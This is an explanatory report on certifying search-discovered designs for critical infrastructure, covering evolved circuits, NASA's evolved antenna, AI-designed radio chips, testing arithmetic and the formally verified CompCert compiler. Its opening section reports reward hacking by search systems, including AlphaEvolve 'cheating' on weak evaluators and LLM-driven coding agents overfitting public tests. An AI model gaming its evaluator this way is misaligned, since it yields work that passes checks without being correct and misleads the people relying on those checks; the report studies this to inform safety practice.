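# Whether safety requirements should limit search-discovered designs in critical infrastructure

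## What search-discovered designs are and how safety approval works

A search-discovered design is a circuit, program or controller that a computer found by generating many candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. Some of these designs outperform anything engineers had drawn up by hand, and they are already used in chips, compilers, aircraft software and data centers. Safety approval of aircraft systems and reactor controls has long relied on designers who could tell an inspector what each part was for and which dangers they had considered. Often nobody can do that for a search-discovered design, so regulators have to decide whether to allow such designs in critical infrastructure at all and, if so, what evidence to require.

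### The search loop

A search generates a candidate design, scores it, keeps it if the score is good, then varies it and repeats. The program or measurement that does the scoring is called the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a textbook example, in which the task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a loop of four. The score is the number of lines minus a penalty for forbidden shapes. The search starts from a random network, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It stops when no small change improves the score.

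Evolutionary search runs this loop on a whole population of candidates. It copies the better ones with random changes, sometimes combines two, and drops the worse ones. Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually a neural network, by running it in a simulator and adjusting its internal numbers so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. Dynamic programming uses no random trials. It starts from a mathematical model of how a system moves from one state to the next, with a penalty for each bad outcome, and works backward to find the action with the lowest total penalty in every state. Its answer is the best possible for that model, but that answer is a table that may hold millions of entries, none of which an engineer chose.

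In the newest form, a language model does the variation step by rewriting program code. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system of this kind. They mostly had it evolve programs that search for a solution within a time limit, so that one slow call to the language model leads to millions of trials that each take little compute. People still decide what the search is for. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user gives AlphaEvolve a statement of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that the system cannot modify. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that when the code is for a chip, the system then compiles each rewrite, scores it, and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the pool. Here "correct" can mean only that a program passed the evaluator's checks.

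### Why the products can resist checking

A search keeps the designs that score well, however they achieve the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of the results. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They commanded forces so large that the number exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle stop. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code by evolution, had to fix a sorting routine whose tests checked only that the output was in order, and its repair passed by always returning an empty list. In another case, a candidate deleted the files that held the right answers, after which the test gave full marks to every candidate.

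Those systems were small, and the researchers noticed the problems and fixed their evaluators. Newer searches behave similarly. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, for instance when the evaluator checked only separate points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive. A safety requirement that must hold in every state has the same weakness if engineers check it only in sampled states.

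Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured a milder version. They studied 121 runs of four systems in which language models evolve code. For the runs on programming-contest problems, they took the programs that did best on the public tests and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that gains on the public tests failed to carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite a higher public score. The sample was small, at 30 run-problem pairs, but it shows why a high score from the search itself is poor evidence.

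The design also comes without a rationale. Engineers divide a system into parts with separate jobs, partly so that they can check each part alone. Nothing in the search loop produces such divisions unless they improve the score. A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s became famous because he struggled to explain how it worked. A log of the search is little help. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the code lines added during their runs were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier, and a reviewer would probably struggle to extract a rationale from such a record.

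How hard a search-discovered design is to understand depends on the form of search. Code from a language model tends to use readable names and familiar idioms, whereas a neural network is a large set of numbers. Sometimes an obscure search program does not matter, because a checker can examine what it produces directly. For example, Georgiev and colleagues could not easily interpret the programs that AlphaEvolve evolved to search for solutions, but they could analyze the mathematical objects those programs found.

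### Critical infrastructure and assurance levels

This report uses "critical infrastructure" broadly, to mean systems whose failure can kill people or cut off a service that many others depend on. Examples include power grids, reactors, aircraft, air traffic control, and the processors and data centers that support much of the rest. Whether a system is critical depends on how it is used. Jackson observes in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that a spreadsheet becomes critical once someone uses it to calculate radiotherapy doses.

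Such a system usually needs certification, a regulator's formal acceptance that it meets the safety requirements for its use. The amount of evidence the regulator wants depends on the assurance level, a grade that reflects how bad a failure would be. For large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure kills several people and usually destroys the airplane. It must be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects it to happen over the entire service life of all airplanes of that type.

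Each failure condition that could cause an accident is usually limited to a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together, divided among the perhaps 100 such failure conditions on a large aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that the limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also note that the aviation requirement excludes software faults. Regulators look to other evidence for those.

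Equipment used only in emergencies, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, needs a different measure, the probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the equipment does not work when needed. The difference between the measures matters a great deal for testing.

### Three kinds of evidence

All safety evidence refers to a specification, a precise statement of what a design must and must not do. Verification means showing that the design meets its specification by testing, analysis or proof.

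Regulators have relied heavily on evidence of a disciplined development process. The FAA uses the term "development assurance" for planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Regulators apply similar reasoning to tools, so a team that wants to skip some checks on a tool's output must first obtain tool qualification by showing that the tool is trustworthy enough.

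Process evidence is indirect and weaker than its paperwork suggests. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepted that better process can lead to better software, but found the correlation too weak to prove that a given system is dependable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and an assessor has no other evidence, the chance of success next time is (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes in a row still leave a one in twelve chance of failure. Process evidence is weaker still for a search-discovered design, because people never carried out one of the steps that development assurance covers, turning requirements into a design. Even Jackson, who argues for direct evidence, points out that without a credible process a certifier cannot know that the software in service is the software that passed.

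Direct evidence concerns the finished design and is equally strong whoever or whatever produced it. It includes tests and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that covers every case within stated assumptions. Equivalence checking, a particularly useful kind of formal verification, proves that a new circuit or program gives the same outputs as a trusted reference for every input. A small trusted program called a proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof could not give practically complete assurance for any real software problem, a judgment that is now outdated. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites an OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes. Taylor,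 who runs an AI company, adds that engineering lags behind.

A proof shows that a design meets its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. Jackson gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software had to block reverse thrust in the air, and the requirement treated turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The wheels did not turn on the wet runway, so the software blocked reverse thrust and the aircraft ran off the end, even though a proof would have shown that the software met its requirement.

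Chips have a further gap because engineers usually prove properties of a behavioral description, while the physical layout and manufacturing process can introduce other faults, as Reddi and Tschand point out in *Week 13*, a post for a Harvard course on chip design. They also worry that if similar AI models write both the design and the properties to check, the same misreading of the requirements can end up in both. Even so, proof and independent checks seem to decide what engineers will use. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers on AI-generated software and chips, concluded that adoption follows the availability of ways to verify the output more than the raw ability of the models.

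Under containment, reviewers accept that a design may fail and examine what surrounds it. FAA guidance tells applicants to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. Backup systems and physical separation are the standard ways to prevent a catastrophe. For software, Jackson recommends an equivalent approach, confining each critical property to one component so that the rest of the code is no longer critical. For a controller that nobody fully understands, that component can be a runtime monitor, a simple trusted device or program that checks the controller's behavior and overrides it before the system crosses a safety limit.

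Containing a failure depends on having safety systems that fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent systems, and using different designs only partly protects against it. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions helped, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Similarly, two searches that use the same faulty simulator could produce designs with the same flaw.

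### The arithmetic of testing

Testing is the most obvious form of direct evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how far it reaches. Suppose a design fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it survives n trials is (1−p)^n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, build on the same expression. To claim with confidence C that the true failure probability is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a design as bad as p would have had at most a 1−C chance of getting through them all. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 1−C and solving for n gives

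n = ln(1−C) / ln(1−p)

At 99% confidence, with no failures seen, the results are these:

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 demands | about 4,600 demands | 3 days at one a minute |
| Below 1 in 10,000 demands | about 46,000 demands | 32 days at one a minute |
| Below 1 in 100,000 per hour | about 460,000 hours | 53 years |
| Below 1 in a billion per hour | about 4.6 billion hours | 525,000 years |

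A thousand copies running side by side would still need 525 years to complete the testing in the last row. Failures during testing increase the amount of testing needed. Jackson, who rounds the first row to 5,000 tests, says that after finding ten bugs the tester would need closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure.

A different statistical approach helps little. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer with no prior opinion about a system's reliability. After seeing the system run for t hours without a failure, this observer should give it a one-half chance of surviving another t hours. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require either observing a billion such hours first or having strong grounds for confidence from another source.

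Going by the table, some safety equipment may be testable to a useful level, such as a protection system that acts rarely and that a simulator can exercise quickly. Software that steers an aircraft continuously is not testable to one in a billion. Butler and Finelli make a similar exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time, but warn that few real-time systems qualify. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its top assurance level, but elsewhere recognizes how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

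The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone can recognize a wrong answer. Search adds another problem because it keeps only the candidates that pass. A candidate that fails on one case in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, so if a search tries 10,000 candidates of that quality, about 3,700 would be expected to pass every test. Passing the tests used in the search is therefore weak evidence that a design is reliable, and only fresh trials that played no part in the search should count.

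Testing every possible input avoids the need for statistics, but it is only practical for small designs. A circuit with 32 input bits and no memory has about 4.3 billion cases, which take 72 minutes to test at a million per second. With 64 input bits, testing would take 585 years even at a billion cases per second.

### Five possible rules

A regulator could treat search-discovered designs in at least five ways, and could combine them.

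1. Exclude them at the highest assurance levels. No feasible test can show a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and the usual process evidence is missing. But a design's origin is a poor guide to its safety, and a ban would shut out even a circuit that comes with a complete proof.

2. Require that a human can explain them. Experts notice absurdities that nobody thought to prohibit: Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met its formal specification with one lens over 20 meters thick. Against this, an explanation can be persuasive and wrong, and regulators already approve systems that the FAA classes as complex, meaning difficult to comprehend without analytical methods.

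3. Require proof or exhaustive testing. Only these cover the rare cases that sampling misses, and they work regardless of how the design arose. Their guarantee stops at the specification and the model, however, and for many controllers nobody has written a specification complete enough to prove.

4. Accept measured performance. What the public cares about is how often things fail, and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that where engineers can measure software reliability, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The trouble is that measurement runs out long before one in a billion per hour, and a search may already have exploited the flaws in the measurement.

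5. Accept them only behind a trusted safeguard. The safety argument then rests on a small component that engineers can test or prove, and the search-discovered part can be as obscure as it likes. This works only if the system has a safe state to fall back on and if no common cause can disable the safeguard when the design fails.

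## Evolved circuits and AI-shaped radio chips

Engineers can measure a physical part on a test bench even if they don't understand it. Bench testing worked well for an antenna that NASA evolved by computer and flew in 2006, but it would have been a poor way to approve the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex ten years earlier. The reasons for this difference help in judging the radio chips that AI now designs.

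### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a computer search to look for a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. The circuit had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into the chip's memory. He limited the search to a corner of 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and which neighbors it took signals from.

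The task would have been easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson supplied neither. The cells react in a few nanoseconds, and each cycle of the tones lasts around 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under those conditions.

The search began with 50 random settings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and scored the setting by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. Earlier experiments that scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold had failed. The final scoring method also needed a small correction to keep the search from getting stuck on useless circuits that passed the input straight to the output.

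In the first generation, the best circuit put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best more or less copied its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks in all, and saw no further change.

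He then looked for the cells that mattered by holding cell outputs constant and keeping every change that did not worsen the circuit's performance. That left 32 cells. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held their outputs constant. One was essential even though nothing used the result it computed. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

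### How the search came to use physics

A logic gate is a handful of transistors that amplify strongly, so the output normally goes to one of two extremes, which designers call 0 and 1. This description holds only while designers follow certain rules, such as letting a signal loop back to an earlier gate only at set moments, usually the tick of a clock, once everything has settled. These rules let designers ignore in-between voltages and stray coupling, and use only rough bounds on delays. Without such rules, Thompson points out, a human designer would have to work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once.

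Thompson imposed none of the rules. His evaluator measured a real chip, so a change that raised the score survived whether it worked through logic or through a stray electrical effect. A search that used a digital simulator for scoring could not have found this circuit, because the simulator leaves out those effects.

Later probing explained only part of the circuit's behavior. While the input is high, every feedback loop settles within about 20 nanoseconds and then stays still. Yet the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate logic chips ever reproduced this. The best guess was that some unidentified capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, which explains their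 influence.

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it evolved, centered on about 31°C. At both 43°C and 23.5°C, the output flickered for one of the two tones. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. It also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Tests on only the original chip, at the original temperature, would not have revealed these problems.

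### NASA's antenna

The Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission used three 25-kilogram satellites to measure the effects of solar activity on Earth's magnetic field for three months. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for them. They searched over short programs for building an antenna, with instructions such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle", and a simulator calculated how each resulting antenna would radiate. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team ran two evolutionary algorithms with different ways of representing antennas, and built the best design from each.

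The antenna had a short list of requirements. It had to transmit at 8,470 megahertz and receive at about 7,209, reflect little of the signal back at either frequency, and radiate strongly enough in directions 40 to 80 degrees from its axis. It also had to weigh under 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimeters across.

During flight-qualification testing, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also had to cover directions near its axis. The symmetry of the first design's four identical arms left a dead spot there. Linden and colleagues switched to a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to build precisely. They also added a penalty for uneven coverage, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. Within a month they had a new antenna, a bent wire that looks rather like a damaged paper clip.

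The built antenna met the requirements in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs radio waves to prevent echoes. The team then compared evolved antennas with a contractor's conventional design on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two conventional antennas together reached 38% efficiency, one of each type reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The mission, which NASA launched on March 22, 2006, carried the first computer-evolved hardware to go into space.

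Measurement was enough here partly because the search had used a simulator, so the chamber gave independent evidence that the search could not have exploited. The antenna also had very few operating conditions: two frequencies and a hemisphere of directions, which the evaluator sampled every 5 degrees. Sampling is safer here than for most requirements because a small antenna's radiation pattern cannot change abruptly between neighboring directions. A bent wire also has no memory, so the signals it has carried cannot change how it behaves later. The mission was also short, so the antenna had to survive for only three months.

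Testing in the chamber could not check the requirements themselves. If the orbit had changed after launch instead of before, a fully qualified antenna would have had a dead spot where the mission needed coverage.

### Inverse design of radio chips

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Besides transistors, they contain passive metal structures that filter, split and combine signals. Engineers usually pick a known shape for these structures, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. Inverse design instead starts from the desired behavior and searches for a shape that produces it.

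Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published the best-known example in *Nature Communications* in 2024. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes the method. The researchers divided a small area of chip into a grid of 10 by 10 to 25 by 25 pixels, each either metal or empty. They simulated many random patterns and trained a neural network to predict from the picture alone how a pattern would pass, reflect and radiate signals. Then they generated 4,000 random patterns, used the network to pick those whose predicted behavior was closest to the target, altered these at random to make another 4,000, and repeated the process.

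The network speeds up the design process. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that a 15-by-15 grid allows 2^225 patterns, a 68-digit number. Its network predicts the behavior of one pattern in under a millisecond. At Princeton, designing a structure 300 micrometers across took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

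The researchers had some of the chips made in a standard industrial process, and these performed much as the network had predicted. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites the group's later power amplifiers for 30 to 120 gigahertz, presented in 2025. In *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Toohey (2026) summarizes an article in which Sengupta reports prototypes that beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

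In a widely quoted remark, Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." In MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* he contrasts them with classical designs, which engineers assemble piece by piece so that the signal flows as they intend. An engineer can identify a spiral as an inductor, but nobody can say what component a patch of pixels resembling a QR code is. He also said that there are "pitfalls that still require human designers to correct".

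A group at the University of Southern California then searched structures with up to seven layers of metal. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna's program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, flips one pixel at a time, runs a full simulation and undoes any change that does not help. The program uses no neural network because the group estimates that producing the training data would take decades. A commercial foundry made the chips, including a power amplifier with over 30% efficiency. Chenna and his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, both said the group had no explanation for why the shapes work.

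Good performance may not require strange shapes, though. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization*, a November 2026 paper, notes that arbitrary pixel changes can break connections or violate manufacturing rules, and reports better results from a more constrained search that adjusts local features of the geometry. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had a language model design a transmitter for 240 to 251 gigahertz with standard engineering software. Its blocks are familiar to radio engineers and include an oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna. A rule aimed at "AI-designed chips" would cover this transmitter as well as the chips that resemble QR codes.

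### Knowing why and knowing what

Engineers can predict what a shape will do without knowing why it works. Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, apply to a random-looking piece of metal just as they do to a spiral. A field simulator solves them for either shape without any information about what each part is for.

A passive structure is also simple seen from outside. Suppose it has two connections, or ports. If a1 and a2 are the waves going in at a given frequency, and b1 and b2 the waves coming out, then

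b1 = S11·a1 + S12·a2

b2 = S21·a1 + S22·a2

The four S values, called scattering parameters, completely describe the structure's behavior at its ports at that frequency. Because the equations are linear, the response to any mixture of signals is the sum of the responses to each one. A rare combination of inputs therefore can't trigger new behavior, as it can in large digital circuits, where that risk makes testing so hard.

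In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that summarized a filter in 114 numbers, which represent three scattering parameters, each with two components, at 19 frequencies. (The fourth parameter is redundant because such a filter passes signals equally well in both directions.) The filter they built let signals through up to 7 gigahertz and cut their power by more than 20 decibels, a factor of 100, beyond 9.5 gigahertz. Its measured performance closely matched the simulation.

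Zhou and colleagues then partly explained how the filter works. They moved a tiny crystal probe over it while it was running and mapped the electric field. At frequencies that the filter passes, the signal followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, much as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cutoff, standing waves formed, similar to those in a conventional filter made of coupled lines. They say only that the behavior "somewhat" corresponds to conventional designs.

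Thompson's circuit fails on both counts, because nobody could explain exactly why it worked and no simulation reproduced its behavior. Amplifiers fall in between. Their transistors respond differently to strong and weak signals, so engineers can't predict the output by simply adding the responses to separate signals. They have to test amplifiers across signal strengths and supply voltages as well as frequencies.

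### What qualification tests can miss

ZME Science argues that black-box designs could fail in unforeseen ways in medical devices, vehicles or communication systems, and that engineers may find the faults harder to trace. For passive parts, the difficulty of tracing faults seems the more serious concern. An engineer who knows what each piece of a filter does can guess which piece has cracked, while someone with an unexplained pixelated design may have to replace the whole filter.

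One reply is that qualification has never required an explanation of a part's shape. Testers shake, heat and cool the part and measure whether it still meets the specification. NASA accepted the ST5 antenna this way. An aircraft already has to survive the loss of any single component, so its safety should not depend on understanding one filter. This reply is convincing for passive parts if the tests cover the conditions of use, but four kinds of condition are easy to miss.

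Temperature sensitivity is the easiest problem to fix. Tech Briefs describes simulations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which a logic gate evolved for 27°C got steadily worse as the temperature rose to 180°C. A search does not select for any margin beyond the temperatures at which it scores candidates. Testing in a temperature chamber would catch this if the specification named the full operating range.

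Variation between copies takes more effort to address. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but said even this might not be enough. He was right to be cautious, because if ten chips all work, the testing formula given earlier gives 99% confidence only that fewer than 37% of all copies are bad. Manufacturers can avoid relying on a sample by measuring every copy, which is practical for a filter with a few ports. They can also simulate likely manufacturing errors. In the filter that Zhou and colleagues built, some pixels on the signal path touch only at their corners, joined by a small overlap of metal. A slightly over-etched copy could lose that contact, so a reviewer should ask for a simulation of that error.

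Interference depends on what surrounds the part. The NASA team measured its antennas on a spacecraft mock-up because nearby metal changes how an antenna radiates. A chip structure measured alone may likewise behave differently beside a busy circuit. In Thompson's experiment, the unused cells all held constant values. His circuit depended on stray coupling, so an active circuit nearby could well have disrupted it. Interference can also come from frequencies outside the specification. The network used to design Zhou and colleagues' filter covered only 1 to 10 gigahertz, so nothing in the search discouraged a design that lets interference through at 20 gigahertz.

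Aging is the hardest to test, because nobody can wait 20 years for the result. Engineers instead run parts hot and extrapolate, which requires knowing what wears out and how heat speeds it up. They largely know this for a pixelated filter made in a standard process, because the metal ages the same way in any shape and a simulation can show where current crowds into a narrow contact. They could not extrapolate for Thompson's circuit, because nobody had identified the effect that produced its timing.

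A partial analysis of Thompson's circuit was enough to answer one safety question, whether its internal dynamics could make it misbehave after months of normal operation. A short scoring test cannot reveal that kind of failure, but every high half-cycle of the input forces the circuit back to the same logic state, which makes the failure very unlikely. A regulator could ask for similar analyses of particular failures without demanding a complete explanation of the circuit. For passive parts, a sensible rule would accept measurements over the full range of use if an independent field simulation agrees with them and the manufacturer checks each copy. If no simulation can reproduce a part's behavior, as with Thompson's circuit, good test results should not be enough for a safety-critical role unless something simpler can take over when the part fails.

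## Optimizing compilers in aircraft and nuclear plants

Engineers can interpolate between measurements of an antenna but not between tests of software, as the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of nuclear authorities and technical advisers from nine countries, points out in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). A program that gives the right answer for 126 and 127 may give a wrong one for 128. Builders of the most critical software have therefore been wary of tools that rewrite their code, and they often turned off compiler optimization entirely.

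### What a compiler does

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. An optimizing compiler also looks for instructions that do the same job faster or in less memory. It may compute a repeated expression only once, drop a calculation whose result is never used, or keep a value in a register, one of a few very fast storage slots inside the processor. Some of these steps are small automated searches.

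A compiler bug can silently produce machine code that behaves differently from the source code, an error called miscompilation. Many safety checks, from code reviews to formal proofs, examine only the source code, so they can miss these errors. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testers reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tried silently generated wrong code for some valid program. According to Regehr (2026), whose research group produced Csmith, the vast majority of the bugs that random testing finds in professional compilers are in the optimizer, so turning optimization off was a reasonable precaution.

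### Why flight software went without optimization

Developers of airborne software usually satisfy regulators by following a standard called DO-178C. Its strictest level, level A, applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, such as flight controls. At level A, developers must test the program against its requirements, and the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is off, three tests are enough: one where both conditions are true, and one for each condition being false alone.

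Developers can measure this coverage on the source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code. So they have to trace the machine code back to the source and show that the compiler added nothing that the tests missed. Some compilers, for example, insert checks on array bounds.

*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, explains how this led Airbus to forbid optimization. The paper refers to DO-178B, the previous edition, but AdaCore, which sells tools for such software, describes the main change in DO-178C as the addition of supplements on newer techniques.

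Airbus engineers specify flight-control laws as diagrams made of standard symbols, such as an addition or a filter. A program equivalent to a complete flight-control program had about 3,600 diagrams but used only 145 different symbols. A qualified code generator turned each symbol into a fixed piece of C. Without compiler optimization, each symbol always produced one of a few patterns of machine code, so Airbus could verify those patterns once instead of rechecking every diagram after each compilation. This method would not have worked with optimization, because the machine code for a symbol would then depend on the symbols around it.

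Timing analysis relied on the same patterns. Airbus has to show that no task can overrun its time slot, and engineers sometimes had to give the analysis tool a hint, for example that a certain number always lies between 0 and 9. They attached the hint to an instruction at a known position in the pattern, and an optimizer could have moved that instruction.

Airbus itself chose to ban compiler optimizations. It could not inspect its commercial compiler's internals, and keeping the patterns in the compiled code stable was the safest way to verify all of it.

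Two companions to DO-178C offer another route. DO-330 explains how to obtain tool qualification, which AdaCore notes is specific to each project. DO-333 covers formal methods and allows proof to replace some testing. A proof about the source code could therefore replace some tests on the machine code, but only if the team can also show that the compiler preserves what the proof established.

### A compiler with a proof

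CompCert, a C compiler developed at the French research institute Inria and first made public in 2008, was built to provide that assurance. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues describe how it works in *CompCert* (2018). The compiler translates C to machine code in 20 steps, through 11 intermediate languages. For each language, the developers defined exactly what every program does, including whether it finishes and which inputs and outputs it performs, in what order. They then proved that each step preserves the program's behavior, and chained these proofs together. The whole proof is 100,000 lines long and took six person-years. The proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq, confirms it.

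The theorem applies when CompCert compiles a source program without reporting an error. The machine code can then observably do only what the source program allows, except that it may replace undefined behavior with something definite.

The condition about errors lets CompCert use searches that nobody has proved correct. One example is register allocation, which assigns a program's values to registers so that no two values needed at the same time share one. A good assignment is hard to find but easy to check. According to the CompCert project's news page, its register allocator has relied on checking the result afterward since June 2013. Unproved code searches for an assignment, and a checker that has been proved correct confirms that every instruction still receives the right values. If the search goes wrong, the check fails and the compiler stops with an error instead of producing bad code.

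Bedin França and colleagues suggested also using proven checkers for more ambitious optimizations, because proving a checker correct once can take much less work than proving the optimization itself. In principle, a language model could search for the optimizations, and the checker's proof would still hold.

Because of the exception for undefined behavior, users need separate evidence that their source code contains none. For example, C does not define what happens if a program writes to the third slot of an array that has only two. The machine code may then overwrite something unrelated, or CompCert may drop the write altogether. The proof also leaves out some steps, including part of the parsing and the final assembly and linking. CompCert's release notes for July 2023 mention fixes to "the unverified C front-end", so bugs do turn up outside the proof. The theorem does not cover speed either,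 so control software still needs a separate timing analysis.

### What Airbus and MTU gained

Bedin França and colleagues compiled the 3,600 files with CompCert and compared the output with that of Airbus's usual compiler, run with optimizations off. The worst-case execution time per task fell by 10.6% on average, and the code shrank by 13.8%. Most of the gain came from keeping values in registers instead of repeatedly moving them to and from memory. Diagrams with a typical execution time improved by 12.6%, but the slowest improved by only 3.8%, since many spend their time exchanging data with other hardware. In a few cases the optimized code was slower.

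The team also needed a replacement for its fixed patterns. CompCert lets programmers mark a point in the source code and name the variables that matter there. The theorem treats each mark as an output, so the machine code must reach the marks in the same order and with the same values as the source code. In one example, the optimizer produced different machine code for two copies of the same symbol, but the marks still identified the register that held the variable. Airbus engineers could therefore trace the code and pass hints to the timing tool without having to recognize fixed patterns.

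The study left open how regulators would interpret DO-178 for a compiler of this kind. The answer came 14 years later, in March 2026, when the CompCert project announced that its compiler had qualified for a new computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprops. This was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-330 and DO-333 for their choice of compiler. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests that would otherwise show that the machine code meets its detailed requirements and is robust.

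Nuclear engineers adopted compiler optimization earlier than aircraft engineers did. MTU Friedrichshafen makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear plants, each supplying up to 7 megawatts of electricity. If the grid fails, these generators may have to power the reactor's control and cooling systems. MTU had compiled the engine control software with optimization off to keep the code traceable and avoid bugs in the optimizer. New compiler bugs still appeared from time to time, and MTU had to evaluate each one and sometimes change its code. Kästner and colleagues found that switching to the CompCert compiler with optimization on reduced worst-case processor load by about 28% and worst-case stack memory use by about 40%.

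Both comparisons used a compiler with optimization turned off as the baseline. They show how much performance the old precaution gave up, but not how CompCert compares with an ordinary compiler with full optimization.

MTU qualified CompCert in 2017 under IEC 60880, a standard for the most important safety software in nuclear plants, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*. (AbsInt sells CompCert.) The evidence behind this went well beyond the proof:

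| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Source code | An analyzer, Astrée, to prove that the code has no undefined behavior |
| Preprocessing with an ordinary tool | A test suite covering the limited subset of C that MTU allows |
| Compilation | CompCert's proof, plus a public test suite for the unproved parts |
| Assembly and linking with ordinary tools | A checker, Valex, that compares the final program with CompCert's own output |
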